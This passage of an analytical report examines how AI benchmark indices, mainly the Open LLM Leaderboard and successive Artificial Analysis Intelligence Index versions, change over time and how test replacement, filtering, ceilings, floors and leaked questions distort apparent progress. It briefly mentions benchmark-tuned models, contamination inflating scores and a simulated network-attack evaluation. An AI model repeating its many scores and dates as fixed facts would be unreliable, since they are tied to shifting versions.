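The 9-point rise within the second version also doesn't measure only growth in capability. In February 2025 Hugging Face regraded 3,751 submissions after finding that its software had rejected correct MATH answers, according to *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings*. The average MATH score rose by 4.66 points, which raised the six-test average by 0.8 points. The number of entries also grew from a small set of selected models to more than 4,500, and a larger group tends to have a higher maximum.

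Hugging Face never joined the two versions on one scale. It moved the old results to a separate site, the *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive*, and its launch post compared the versions through rankings and plots of individual tests. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also analyses the versions in two separate studies. Joining the scales would require models with results from both versions, and some exist. StableLM 2 Zephyr 1.6B, for example, averages 50.0 in the old archive and also has second-version results on Hugging Face.

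*Challenging Human-Level Models*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's site, reports that some of these models' ranks shifted by up to 59 places. The maintainers picked out five models whose ranks had stayed relatively stable.

| Model | Rank at the second version's launch | Second-version average |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B-Instruct | 1 | 43.0 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 2 | 36.7 |
| Yi-1.5-34B-Chat | 4 | 33.4 |
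| Command R+ | 5 | |
| Smaug-72B | 6 | |

Any splice that relied on these five alone would overstate how well the versions agree, since the maintainers chose them for their stability.

### A slowdown in AI or a full set of tests

The title of the launch post said that performances were plateauing, and some of the press took this to mean that AI progress itself was slowing. VentureBeat wrote of "an apparent plateau in performance gains" and of a slowdown in breakthroughs across the field. The maintainers blamed the tests, which had become too easy, were contaminated and contained some errors. VentureBeat's article gives no measurements of its own, and it lists multi-turn dialogue and broader non-English testing among the changes, though neither is among the six tests. The leaderboard also covered only open models, so it couldn't have shown a slowdown in the field as a whole.

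Still, the ceiling explains only part of a plateau. An average of 81.3 leaves almost 19 points to gain. On a logistic curve, ignoring guessing, a model that matched the record on each of the six tests would gain about 10 points from one more logit of ability, compared with 25 points at the middle of the scale. Measured growth would therefore fall by 60%, which is a marked slowdown but not a standstill. Wrong answer keys lower the ceiling further, and earlier contamination had already raised scores, leaving less room for growth.

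The best way to check whether progress really plateaued is to compare models from that period on tests where scores could still rise. Hugging Face ran many older models on the second version of the leaderboard, and these four each set a new record in turn among the models discussed here.

| Model | Released | Second-version average |
|---|---|---|
| Yi-34B-Chat | November 2023 | 24.2 |
| Miqu-1-70B | January 2024 | 29.1 |
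| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | April 2024 | 36.7 |
| Qwen2-72B-Instruct | June 2024 | 43.0 |

That is a rise of almost 19 points in about seven months. The real rise was probably somewhat larger, because the first two scores come from the final table, which includes the more generous MATH grading, while the last two date from the launch. The models differ in size and developer, but scores also rose within one product line. Yi-1.5-34B-Chat, released in May 2024, scored 9.1 points more than Yi-34B-Chat, a model of the same size from six months earlier. It improved on all six tests, although nearly two thirds of the gain came from MATH and IFEval.

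Some evidence does support the view that growth had slowed. The base versions of the same two models, without chat training, improved by only 3.3 points, so progress in that half-year may have come more from the later stages of training than from better base models. Epoch AI found a similar split on its Capabilities Index, which includes closed models. After September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering), the frontier rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without such training. Someone who looked only at the older kind of model could reasonably have seen slower growth, but the field as a whole sped up within three months of the plateau headlines.

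Zhang and colleagues give another reason to attribute the stall to the tests. By the third of their four periods, scores on all six first-version tests had stopped rising, and on every test but MMLU, models trained with more computing power did little or no better than models trained with less. On the second version's tests, models trained with more computing power still scored higher. If open models had stopped improving, scores would have stalled on both sets, so the ceiling and contamination together are the better explanation.

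### Which of the new tests were filling up

*Prescriptive Scaling* draws mainly on the second version. Zhang and colleagues combined about 5,000 existing results with their own tests of 2,400 models, some released as late as March 2026. For each test, they estimated a boundary, the score that only 2% of models exceed at a given amount of pretraining compute (the number of calculations in a model's main training run). They fitted this boundary to models from one period, then checked how many models from the next period exceeded it.

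The paper doesn't use the single best score because it depends on how many people submit models and on outliers. One entry, Benchmaxx-Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, whose name is a joke about tuning models to benchmarks, scored 83% on BBH. The next-best model built on the same base, which has about a billion parameters, scored 36%. The paper doesn't investigate why. To the nearest per cent, 83% is also the highest BBH score in the leaderboard's final table, so a series tracking the best BBH score over time may well end with this small model.

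| Test | Boundary at 10²⁴ calculations | Change between periods |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 82.8% | Rose early, then settled |
| BBH | 70.0% | Stable |
| MATH Level 5 | 53.9% | Kept rising |
| GPQA | 42.4% | Stable |
| MuSR | 53.5% | Stable |
| MMLU-Pro | 56.3% | Stable |

A stable boundary means that newer models did no better than older ones trained with the same amount of compute. It differs from saturation because scores on GPQA or MMLU-Pro could still rise, but only with more compute. On MATH, developers got higher scores from the same compute, presumably through better training methods. MATH was also one of the tests without a safeguard against leaks. The paper's contamination check covered AIME 2025, not MATH, and found no clear sign of inflated scores.

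MATH scores rose fastest and came close to the maximum. Zhang and colleagues estimated that, between the start and end of their data, the boundary for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on MATH and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. For a model that made both gains, MATH would have added 15 points to its six-test average and MMLU-Pro, after the correction for chance, about 7. With MATH at 94%, further gains on it could add at most 1 more point. An index built on these six tests would therefore have risen more slowly after 2025 even if models had kept improving at the same rate.

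### Retirement in 2025

Hugging Face closed the leaderboard before that could happen. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) reports that it closed on 13 March 2025 with 4,576 models in the second version. According to Kearns, the maintainers said they closed it because the tests missed newer abilities in reasoning and in agentic work, where a model carries out a task over many steps. Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* page puts the total since 2023 at over 11,000 models.

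A day after the closure, burtenshaw posted a list of replacements on the company's site, including Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes, and GAIA, which tests agents. None continued the leaderboard's series of scores. One user replied that the leaderboard had only needed new datasets every few months, which would have kept the rankings useful but added a version break each time.

Unlike the first version, the second still left plenty of room for higher scores when it closed. Its top average was 52.1 and its best raw GPQA score was 47%.

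## The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, from version 1 to version 5

Artificial Analysis has published its index since January 2024 and has changed the tests many times, whereas Hugging Face replaced its leaderboard's tests once and closed the leaderboard less than nine months later. Version 4.0 of the index, in use at the start of 2026, had ten tests. When version 5.0 came out in late October, six of the ten were gone and newer editions had replaced the other four.

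### What each version changed

The table combines Artificial Analysis's published version history with the top scores reported around each launch. The history lists only dates for version 2.0, but later entries show that this version included MATH-500 and the 2024 AIME competition. The row for version 3.0 also covers versions 2.1 and 2.2, released the month before.

| Version | Start | Tests dropped | Tests added | Top score at launch |
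|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 11 Feb 2025 | | | |
| 3.0 | 2 Sept 2025 | MATH-500, AIME 2024 | AIME 2025, IFBench, AA-LCR, Terminal-Bench Hard, τ²-Bench Telecom | 73 by December |
| 4.0 | Jan 2026 | MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench, AIME 2025 | GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience, CritPt | 50 (GPT-5.2) |
| 4.1 | 16 June 2026 | IFBench, Terminal-Bench Hard, τ²-Bench Telecom | Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking | 60 (Claude Fable 5) |
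| 4.2 | 4 Sept 2026 | GPQA Diamond | AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf | |
| 4.3 | 7 Sept 2026 | Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking | Terminal-Bench 4.0, AutomationBench-AA | 53 (Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra) |
| 5.0 | 27 Oct 2026 | GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR, Humanity's Last Exam, CritPt | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, HLE-Diamond, CritPt v2 (hard subset) | 58 (Claude Opus 5.5) |

For most of 2025, the index tested whether models could answer questions, solve competition mathematics problems and write short programs. Version 2.1 replaced the 2024 AIME with the 2025 one and dropped MATH-500, which Akhtar and colleagues later rated among the very highly saturated tests. It also added IFBench, a test of following precise instructions. A day later, version 2.2 added AA-LCR, which requires reasoning over long documents.

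Version 3.0 added two agent tests: τ²-Bench Telecom and an early edition of Terminal-Bench. In τ²-Bench Telecom, a model acts as a phone company's support agent. It passes if, for example, the simulated customer's mobile data works at the end of the conversation.

In January 2026, Artificial Analysis removed three tests from version 4.0 of the index that developers liked to cite in their marketing. VentureBeat said such tests were going out of date almost as fast as the models improved. The replacements were GDPval-AA (professional work), CritPt (research-level physics) and AA-Omniscience (factual recall, with a reward for not making up answers). The top score fell from 73 to 50, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*. Another report, *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, gives GPT-5.2 a score of 51. Artificial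 Analysis adjusted the GDPval-AA ratings during version 4.0, which may explain the extra point.

Artificial Analysis presented version 4.1 as a shift towards agent tasks. It dropped IFBench because the test no longer separated the best models, and moved to harder editions of the two agent tests from version 3.0. Claude Fable 5 led with a score of 60 but was not available to users at the time, so a frontier series limited to available models would start this version at 56, the score of Claude Opus 4.8.

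The June break is easy to miss in the published top scores. On 31 May, Claude Opus 4.8 had the top score of 61, according to a copy of the ranking in lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026). Its score fell to 56 on the new version, but the top score fell by only one point because a stronger model had arrived.

Artificial Analysis had been planning version 5 for months and had held back updates to keep the index stable during a run of major model releases. In early September, it decided that frontier models were advancing too quickly to wait and released version 4.2, which removed GPQA Diamond as saturated and added two tests of office work. AA-Briefcase consists of projects that take several weeks of simulated work. GDP.pdf consists of questions about 4,592 pages of professional documents, and answers receive credit only if they meet every criterion. Version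 4.3 followed three days later, on 7 September, according to the changelog in Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*, with a harder version of Terminal-Bench and a new test of business workflows.

Version 5.0 was a larger change. By weight, 35% of it is tests carried over from version 4.3, 35% is revised editions of older tests, and 30% is new tests. The new tests are FrontierCode 2.0, which grades changes to real software projects on whether a maintainer would accept them, and Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 scientific research tasks. Among the tests scored in per cent, the best results at launch ranged from 33% on GDP.pdf to 78% on AutomationBench-AA (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

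Maintainers can make room for scores to rise without writing new questions by dropping the easy ones. CritPt v2, one of the revised tests, has 70 questions, but the index uses only 40 because seven frontier models solved the other 30 in all five attempts. If a model solves all 30 easy questions, a score of s on the hard subset corresponds to (30 + 40s)/70 on the full set, so GPT-6 Astra's 72% would be 84%. Its lead over Claude Opus 5.5 is 11 points on the subset but would be about 6 on the full set. Dropping the 30 questions makes the differences between models that solve them all 1.75 times as large.

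### From exam questions to long tasks

The weights show what the index has measured since June 2026. All figures are percentages of the total.

| Component | 4.1 | 4.2 and 4.3 | 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase (office projects) | | 15 | 15 |
| GDPval-AA (professional work) | 20 | 10 | |
| τ³-Banking, then AutomationBench-AA (business workflows) | 14 | 5 | 5 |
| GDP.pdf (professional documents) | | 10 | 5 |
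| Terminal-Bench | 16 | 10 | 10 |
| SciCode (programs for scientific problems) | 8 | 10 | |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | | | 15 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | | | 15 |
| CritPt | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, then HLE-Diamond (expert questions) | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| GPQA Diamond | 6 | | |
| AA-Omniscience | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| AA-LCR | 6 | 5 | |
| **Tests in which the model uses tools** | 50 | 40 | 70 |
| **Tests with private questions or answers** | 18 | 40, then 45 | 60 |

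Only two of the ten tests in version 3.0 were agent tests. In version 5.0, tests in which models use tools make up 70% of the weight, including CritPt, which now lets models run code. The rise was uneven because version 4.2 took more weight from three agent tests than it gave to AA-Briefcase. The index has not included competition mathematics since January 2026, and it dropped graduate-level multiple-choice questions when it removed GPQA Diamond in September.

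These changes affect both what the index measures and how hard it is. If a new version were only harder, it would lower scores but leave the models in the same order, apart from chance. In September 2026, the order changed within four days. On 3 September, under version 4.1.1, GPT-6 Astra scored 61, level with the older GPT-5.6 Sol and 5 points behind Claude Fable 5.1, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). On 7 September, under version 4.3, Astra was level with Fable 5.1 and 6 points ahead of Sol, so OpenAI's measured progress from one flagship model to the next rose from zero to 6 points without any new model.

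Most of that progress already appeared in version 4.2, where Artificial Analysis found that Astra led Sol by 4 points. The two new tests explain only about one of those points. Astra's lead of 85 rating points on AA-Briefcase adds 0.6 points on the index, and its lead of 5 percentage points on GDP.pdf adds 0.5. The rest must come from the older tests, through new weights, changes in grading and the removal of GPQA Diamond. Halving the weight of GDPval-AA and cutting that of τ³-Banking by almost two thirds would increase Astra's lead if it had done no better than Sol on those tests. Reweighting can therefore change the lead more than the new tests featured in an announcement.

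On the newer tests, models also score higher when they work longer. On version 5.0, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which cost ten times as much per task. The gap between GPT-6.1 Sol's scores at its lowest and highest settings was 10 points on version 4.3 and 20 on version 5.0. A frontier series uses each model's best setting, so it can rise because developers allow more spending per task. Claude Fable 5.2, the leader in November, cost $26.54 per task, compared with $10.04 for Claude Opus 5.5 at the launch of version 5.0.

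Artificial Analysis has moved to private tests so that developers can't tune their models to the questions. If such tuning raised earlier scores, the switch removes that increase all at once, and the loss looks like part of the drop caused by harder questions. Later gains are then more likely to reflect real ability.

Open-weight models did poorly on version 5.0. The best one, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 3 points behind the leader on version 4.3 and 12 points behind on version 5.0. (Moonshot had announced the release of its weights but had not yet published them.) More than half of the 12-point gap comes from two tests whose questions are public. Kimi trailed Claude Opus 5.5 by 31 points on HLE-Diamond and by 25 on Terminal-Bench-Science, which together account for 6.9 points of the gap. Private tests may have contributed to the rest, but the change of subject matter contributed at least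 as much to the gap.

### How to read the score of 65

By November 2026 the top score was 65, which Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives for that model on version 5.0.1. This looks like a decline of 8 points from the 73 of December 2025, but a gain of 12 points in about two months from the 53 of early September. Models with scores on both version 4.3 and version 5.0 help to interpret the apparent gain.

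| Model | Version 4.3 | Version 5.0 | Version 5.0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 58 | 59 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | 57 | about 57 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 55 | 46 | |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | | | 65 |

The first 5 of the 12 points came before version 5.0. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* gives it a score of 58 on version 4.3.2. The change to version 5.0 did not change the top score. In November, Opus 5.5 had a score of 59, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The extra point probably comes from version 5.0.1, which regraded all models on CritPt. Claude Fable 5.2 added the last 6 points. This is the best-supported part of the rise because it compares two models on the same tests with the same grading.

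The top score was the same before and after the October break by coincidence. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives that model a score of 55 on version 4.3.2, but its score fell by 9 points on version 5.0, within days of its release. GPT-6 Astra's score rose by 4 points from 53, which it received at the launch of version 4.3. Two later patches changed how the company judges submissions and calculates Elo ratings, so some of that rise may have come before version 5.0. OpenAI's other model, GPT-6.1 Sol, was 1 point behind Astra in late September, as Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) reported, and 2 points behind it on version 5.0. Claude Opus 5.5's lead over Astra shrank from 5 points to 1, while its lead over Kimi grew from 3 points to 12.

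Tests that stayed in the index provide another check on how much models improved. Between early September and the launch of version 5.0, the best score rose from 59.1% to 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and from 68.5% to 78% on AutomationBench-AA, but stayed at about 33% on GDP.pdf. Models clearly improved over those seven weeks, but the amount varied by task, so an index that gave GDP.pdf more weight would have shown less growth.

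### Shorter-lived versions and yearly rates

Version 2.0 lasted almost six months, version 3.0 about four and version 4.0 about five. Version 4.1 lasted 51 days before a regrading patch, 4.1.1. The patch raised the scores of most models by less than a point, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Version 4.2 lasted three days. The company introduced six numbered versions between 6 August and 27 October 2026.

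The difference from 2025 is smaller than it looks from the version numbers. Three versions also came out between 5 August and 2 September 2025, two of them a day apart. The company also now numbers changes that it once would not have. During version 4.0, it replaced the AI models that graded two of the tests and adjusted the ratings on one without changing the version number. Similar changes later became versions 4.1.1, 4.3.1 and 4.3.2.

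The next table gives the rise in the top score under each version as a yearly rate. Patches count as part of the version they belong to. The rates are hard to interpret for versions that were in use only briefly.

| Version | Top score | Period in 2026 | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 51 to 61 | January to 31 May | about 25 |
| 4.1 | 60 to 66 | 16 June to 3 September | 28 |
| 4.3 | 53 to 58 | 7 September to 27 October | 37 |
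| 5.0 | 58 to 65 | 27 October to 17 November | 122 |

The last column is weak evidence of a steep acceleration, because the 122 is based on three weeks and essentially one new model. At that pace, the index would reach its maximum of 100 in early March 2027. The 37 for version 4.3 is also based on a single release, Claude Opus 5.5, and includes any effect of the two patches.

Even the rate for version 4.0, which covers the longest period, depends heavily on when the series ends. The top score rose in steps. *Gemini Takes the Lead* gives 51 for GPT-5.2, 53 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 57 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and Claude Opus 4.8 later reached 61. Ten days after the series in the table ends, Artificial Analysis announced that Claude Fable 5 was nearly 5 points ahead of any other developer's best model. The highest-scoring of those was GPT-5.5, with 60, so Fable 5 must have scored about 65.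 Including it raises the yearly rate from about 25 points to 33.

The rates for versions 4.0 and 4.1 are close, which might suggest a steady pace of about 25 to 30 points a year through the first eight months of 2026. The published top scores probably can't support a stronger conclusion, because a point reflects a different mix of work in each version, and half of version 4.1 was agent tests. The top scores also omit any progress between the last score on one version and the first on the next. For example, Fable 5's 4-point lead over Opus 4.8 on version 4.1 appears in neither row.

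No version since 2.0 has lasted a full year, so a yearly rate based on one version's published top scores is an extrapolation. The alternative is to score older models on the current tests. Artificial Analysis could still do this in July 2026, when it described the frontier of the index back to late 2022 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Version 5.0 makes this harder. The November page for Claude Fable 5.2 lists 237 models in its class but ranks only 74 of them on the index. Cost is one likely reason, since running Claude Opus 5.5 on version 4.3.2 cost $8,708.

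The index changes often partly because Artificial Analysis describes it as a measure of tasks that reflect how people use AI today. Its tests have to change as people give models longer and more complicated work, which makes it less suitable for measuring growth over several years. Artificial Analysis' *AIトレンド* shows that the company's chart of models by release date still used the Intelligence Index under version 4.3. The company launched the Progress Index, its separate measure of growth, alongside version 5.0.

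Other maintainers handle outdated tests differently. When Vals AI, also a commercial tester, retired GPQA Diamond, it left the old results in place, which keeps past scores stable but ends the series. Epoch AI, a research organisation, keeps one series going by estimating each test's difficulty from the results of models that have taken several tests. Adding a harder test to its index therefore doesn't by itself lower scores, and there is no maximum score. Artificial Analysis instead chooses its weights and treats a percentage point on a hard test the same as one on an easy test. But Epoch AI recalculates its whole index as new results come in, and Globaia warns that earlier scores can shift by a few points.

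## How the difficulty and timing of replacement tests change the slope

A replacement test lowers the index when it arrives and also changes how fast the index rises afterwards. For example, an invented index has three equally weighted tests with difficulties of 0, 1 and 2 logits. The best model's ability is 2 logits and rises by one logit a year. On the logistic response curve, the model scores 88%, 73% and 50% on the three tests, an average of 70%. The slopes at those scores are 10.5, 19.7 and 25 points per logit, so the index is rising at their average, 18.4 points a year.

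The maintainers now replace the easiest test. The table shows what happens with new tests of different difficulty.

| New test's difficulty | Index on the day | Slope on the day | After 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No replacement | 70.4 | 18.4 | 85.5 | 93.8 | 97.6 | 99.1 |
| 3 | 50.0 | 21.4 | 70.4 | 85.5 | 93.8 | 97.6 |
| 4 | 45.0 | 18.4 | 62.7 | 77.8 | 88.9 | 95.2 |
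| 6 | 41.6 | 15.5 | 55.3 | 65.1 | 73.5 | 82.5 |

A test adds most to the slope when its difficulty equals the model's ability, and its contribution falls equally as the test gets easier or harder than that. A replacement therefore makes the index steeper only if its difficulty is closer to the frontier's ability than the old test's was. Here the frontier's ability is 2 logits, and the old test was 2 logits too easy. A replacement of difficulty 3 is only 1 logit too hard, so it makes the index steeper. One of difficulty 4 is 2 logits too hard, so the slope doesn't change at first. One of difficulty 6 is 4 logits too hard and makes the index flatter.

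In the first year, the index gains more with the test of difficulty 3 (20.4 points) than with the test of difficulty 6 (13.7 points). By the fourth year the order has reversed, with gains of 3.8 and 9.1 points. With the hardest replacement, the index gains fewer points in the first year than it does if the maintainers change nothing, but it rises by a larger percentage (33% compared with 21%).

### Tests that no model can do yet

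On its own, the test of difficulty 6 has scores of 1.8%, 4.7%, 11.9%, 26.9% and 50% over the four years. The yearly gains are about 3, 7, 15 and 23 points, although ability rises by the same amount each year. This is called the floor effect. When a test is too hard for every current model, scores barely rise until models get close to its difficulty, and then they rise quickly.

Scores on long tasks can rise from zero even faster when only full completion counts. The Last Ones is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average but never finished the attack. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished in 3 of 10 attempts. The average share of steps completed rose from 50% to 69%, while the share of attempts that finished the attack rose from 0% to 30%.

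A simple calculation explains the speed. If an AI model completes each of 32 steps with probability q, independently of the others, it finishes the task with probability q³². At 90% reliability per step it finishes 3% of the time, at 95% it finishes 19% of the time, and at 99% it finishes 72% of the time. Going from 90% to 99% per step takes a gain of 2.4 logits, whereas going from 3% to 72% on an ordinary logistic curve would take 4.3.

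A component on which models still score zero also holds down the average while other scores rise. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on FrontierCyber, a set of hacking challenges on real software and hardware. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, success rose from 14% to 63% on Easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on Medium ones and from 17% to 39% on Hard ones. Neither model solved an Elite challenge. A simple average of the four tiers would rise by 21.5 points, or by 28.7 without the Elite tier. Sol did about equally well on the three lower tiers, which suggests that it is hard for test makers to aim at a particular level of difficulty for models.

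Sometimes the test set-up creates part of the floor. ARC-AGI-3 consists of puzzle games without instructions, and GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores on it surprised OpenAI, its developer. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company raised them by letting the model keep its earlier reasoning and condense long conversations. In one game, no frontier model on the official leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first, but Sol solved all six with these settings. Five weeks later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the newer model scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with one that preserves reasoning. If a test with a 10% weight in an index rises from the floor to scores like these, a single model release can add 6 to 10 points to the index.

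### Questions chosen because current models fail them

Test makers often find hard questions by trying candidates on current models and keeping the ones the models fail. Some of those failures are bad luck. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of answering correctly on half of the candidate questions and a 50% chance on the other half, and the makers keep every question it fails once. Its initial score on the kept questions is zero, but on a retest it would average 24% without any gain in ability. If the makers keep only questions it fails five times in a row, the retest average drops to 12%.

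*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents 2,500 expert questions that were screened against AI models. An exact-match question passed only if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question passed only if at most one model got it right. Phan and colleagues logged more than 70,000 attempts to write questions the models would fail, which left about 13,000 questions for human review. The same models still scored above zero on the finished exam. GPT-4o got 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. Multiple-choice questions make up 24% of the exam and have at least five options, so guessing could account for almost 5 points. That leaves at most a few points for questions the models missed by chance during screening. Phan and colleagues warn that small rises near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

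The effect can be larger when a different model takes the test. In *The Frontier Must Grow*, Schröder (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to predict what short programs print. One exam consisted of 889 programs that the untrained model had failed four times each. The untrained model got 12 right on a rerun. After one round of training, four versions of the model got between 92 and 131 right, an apparent gain of 9 to 13 percentage points. On a fresh exam of 2,340 unselected programs, the same training raised the average score from 8.3% to 8.7%, well within the margin of error.

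Schröder's fresh exam shows that much of the apparent gain came from testing the model only on questions it had previously failed. After training, success fell by 37 percentage points on the questions that the untrained model had got right and rose by 3.8 points on those it had got wrong. The two changes almost cancel out because the untrained model had got so few right. An exam made only of past failures includes the 3.8-point gain but misses the losses. The remaining 5 to 9 points on the selected exam presumably reflect other differences between the two sets of programs. This is one small model on one narrow task, but the same selection effect can occur with a frontier series. A new model that is no better than the old one, but has different weaknesses, will look better on questions chosen because the old model failed them.

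Selecting questions that one model gets wrong can also make a test harder for other models, though the size of the effect varies. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) introduced a successor to SWAG, a test of choosing what happens next in a scene. The best models had started below 60% on SWAG, but Google's BERT soon reached 86%, close to the human score of 88%. For HellaSwag, the researchers generated wrong endings with a language model, used BERT-Large to detect them, and repeatedly replaced the ones it detected easily. People scored 95.6% on the finished test and BERT-Large scored 47.3%. BERT-Large still did better than any other model tested, and an older system that had scored 59% on SWAG fell to 33%, so the filter had made the test harder for all of them.

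*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) found a clearer penalty for the model used as the filter. The researchers filtered four language tests with each of 18 models in turn. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. All but the weakest models fell several places in the ranking on tests filtered with the same underlying model. Test makers usually filter with the models that hold the record, so a frontier series starts too low after the change and its next gain is too large.

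Choosing questions that a weak model fails lowers frontier models' scores much less than choosing questions that are hard for frontier models. *MedPRMBench* (2026), a test of finding errors in medical reasoning, has a hard subset of 700 items, chosen partly because GPT-4o-mini failed the original question eight times out of eight. Nine frontier models scored 1.5 points lower on the subset than on the full test. HealthBench Hard, by contrast, has 1,000 medical examples picked because they were especially difficult for current frontier models, and *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes average scores on it as often near zero.

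It is impossible to estimate the size of the bias if the test makers don't report how they filtered the questions. For *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, the researchers removed questions that models already solved but didn't specify the models, the threshold or the number of questions removed. The rule behind the hard subset of CritPt v2 is safer, because a hard question is very unlikely to get 35 right answers in a row (five from each of seven models) by luck. METR (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) avoided the problem in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* by choosing mostly realistic tasks without trying to make them as hard as possible, and by writing the 66 shortest ones before seeing any model attempt them.

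Filtering out questions that current models can answer also concentrates bad questions, because models fail a question whose answer key is wrong. Suppose 5% of the candidate questions have a wrong key, and models fail all of these but only 20% of the others. Then 21% of the questions that pass the filter are faulty. Phang and colleagues found that stronger filters kept more of the questions on which human annotators had disagreed. Phan and colleagues estimate that experts dispute 15.4% of the public questions on Humanity's Last Exam. *HLE-Verified* (2026) reports that correcting the exam raised the scores of eight models by 7 to 10 points on average, and by 30 to 40 points on the faulty questions. Filtering can make growth look too fast just after a replacement and too slow later, when scores approach a ceiling lowered by the bad questions.

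A replacement test meant to be equally difficult can turn out harder by accident. When researchers rebuilt ImageNet, a test of image recognition, they matched the new images to the old ones by how often people accepted an image's label. Models still scored 11.7 percentage points lower on the new images. Only about ten people had checked each image, so some unclear images had passed by luck. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) corrected for this in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, which left only 3.6 points of the drop unexplained.

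### When to replace a test

The time between replacements also affects the slope. Suppose each version of the invented index starts with tests one logit below, equal to and one logit above the frontier's ability, so that the top score starts at 50. If ability then rises one logit a year, the top score rises by an average of 21.2 points a year on a version that lasts six months, 20.4 on one that lasts a year, 17.7 over two years and 14.6 over three. Because the rate changes little below a year, shorter versions alone would not explain the steep rates on the latest versions of the Artificial Analysis index, unless ability is rising much faster than one logit a year.

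The date of a change matters most when it falls close to a major release. Suppose a new model raises ability from 2 to 3 in the original example, and the maintainers plan to swap the easiest test for one of difficulty 3. The top score starts and ends at 70.4 whether they make the change just before or just after the release, but the model's apparent effect differs. If the change comes first, the score drops to 50.0 before the release, and the model appears to add 20.4 points. If the release comes first, the score rises to 85.5 before the change, and the model appears to add 15.1 points.

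There are good reasons to wait before changing versions, as Artificial Analysis did before version 4.2. Models released during the same period are scored on the same tests, so buyers can compare them directly. Developers can't complain that the rules changed just before a launch, and analysts get more data points for a slope without a break. Waiting also keeps the maintainers, who may have seen early results, from choosing a date that happens to favour one company.

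If replacement is delayed, the old tests may miss real improvements. GPT-6 Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, appeared only with version 4.2, though new weights and grading also contributed to it. Artificial Analysis announced plans for smaller, more frequent changes when it released that version. Such changes leave room for scores to rise and make each break between versions smaller, but they also leave less time to measure growth under any one version.

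Replacing a test late also gives its questions more time to leak into training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) estimates how much of a score can depend on leaked questions by recalculating the average scores of four models on 20 benchmark entries, with no credit for those questions.

| Model | Original average | Without credit for leaked questions |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 85.2 | 68.6 |
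| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE goes from first place to last. The differences overstate the benefit of leaks, because a model could have solved some of the leaked questions anyway. Still, if ERNIE held the record when maintainers switched to unleaked tests of the same difficulty, the top score could fall by several points, and readers might wrongly conclude that the new tests were harder.

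Replacing a test early limits leaks and ceiling effects but increases the risk of floor effects. In the invented index, the safest choice is a test slightly above the level of current frontier models, with a wide enough range of difficulty to stay useful if models improve faster than expected. With a wide range, however, some questions will always be too easy or too hard to add much to the slope.

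### Tests in areas where developers train hardest

So far, the invented example has assumed that ability rises equally fast on every test. If it doesn't, the slope of the index is

dI/dt = Σ wᵢpᵢ(1 − pᵢ)gᵢ

where gᵢ is the yearly rise in ability, in logits, on component i. With a new test of difficulty 3 and one logit a year everywhere, the slope was 21.4 points a year. If the new test covers an area where ability rises by two logits a year, the slope is 28.0. If ability there rises by only half a logit, it is 18.2, slightly less than before the replacement. The score on the day of the change is 50 in all three cases, so it gives no hint of which slope will follow.

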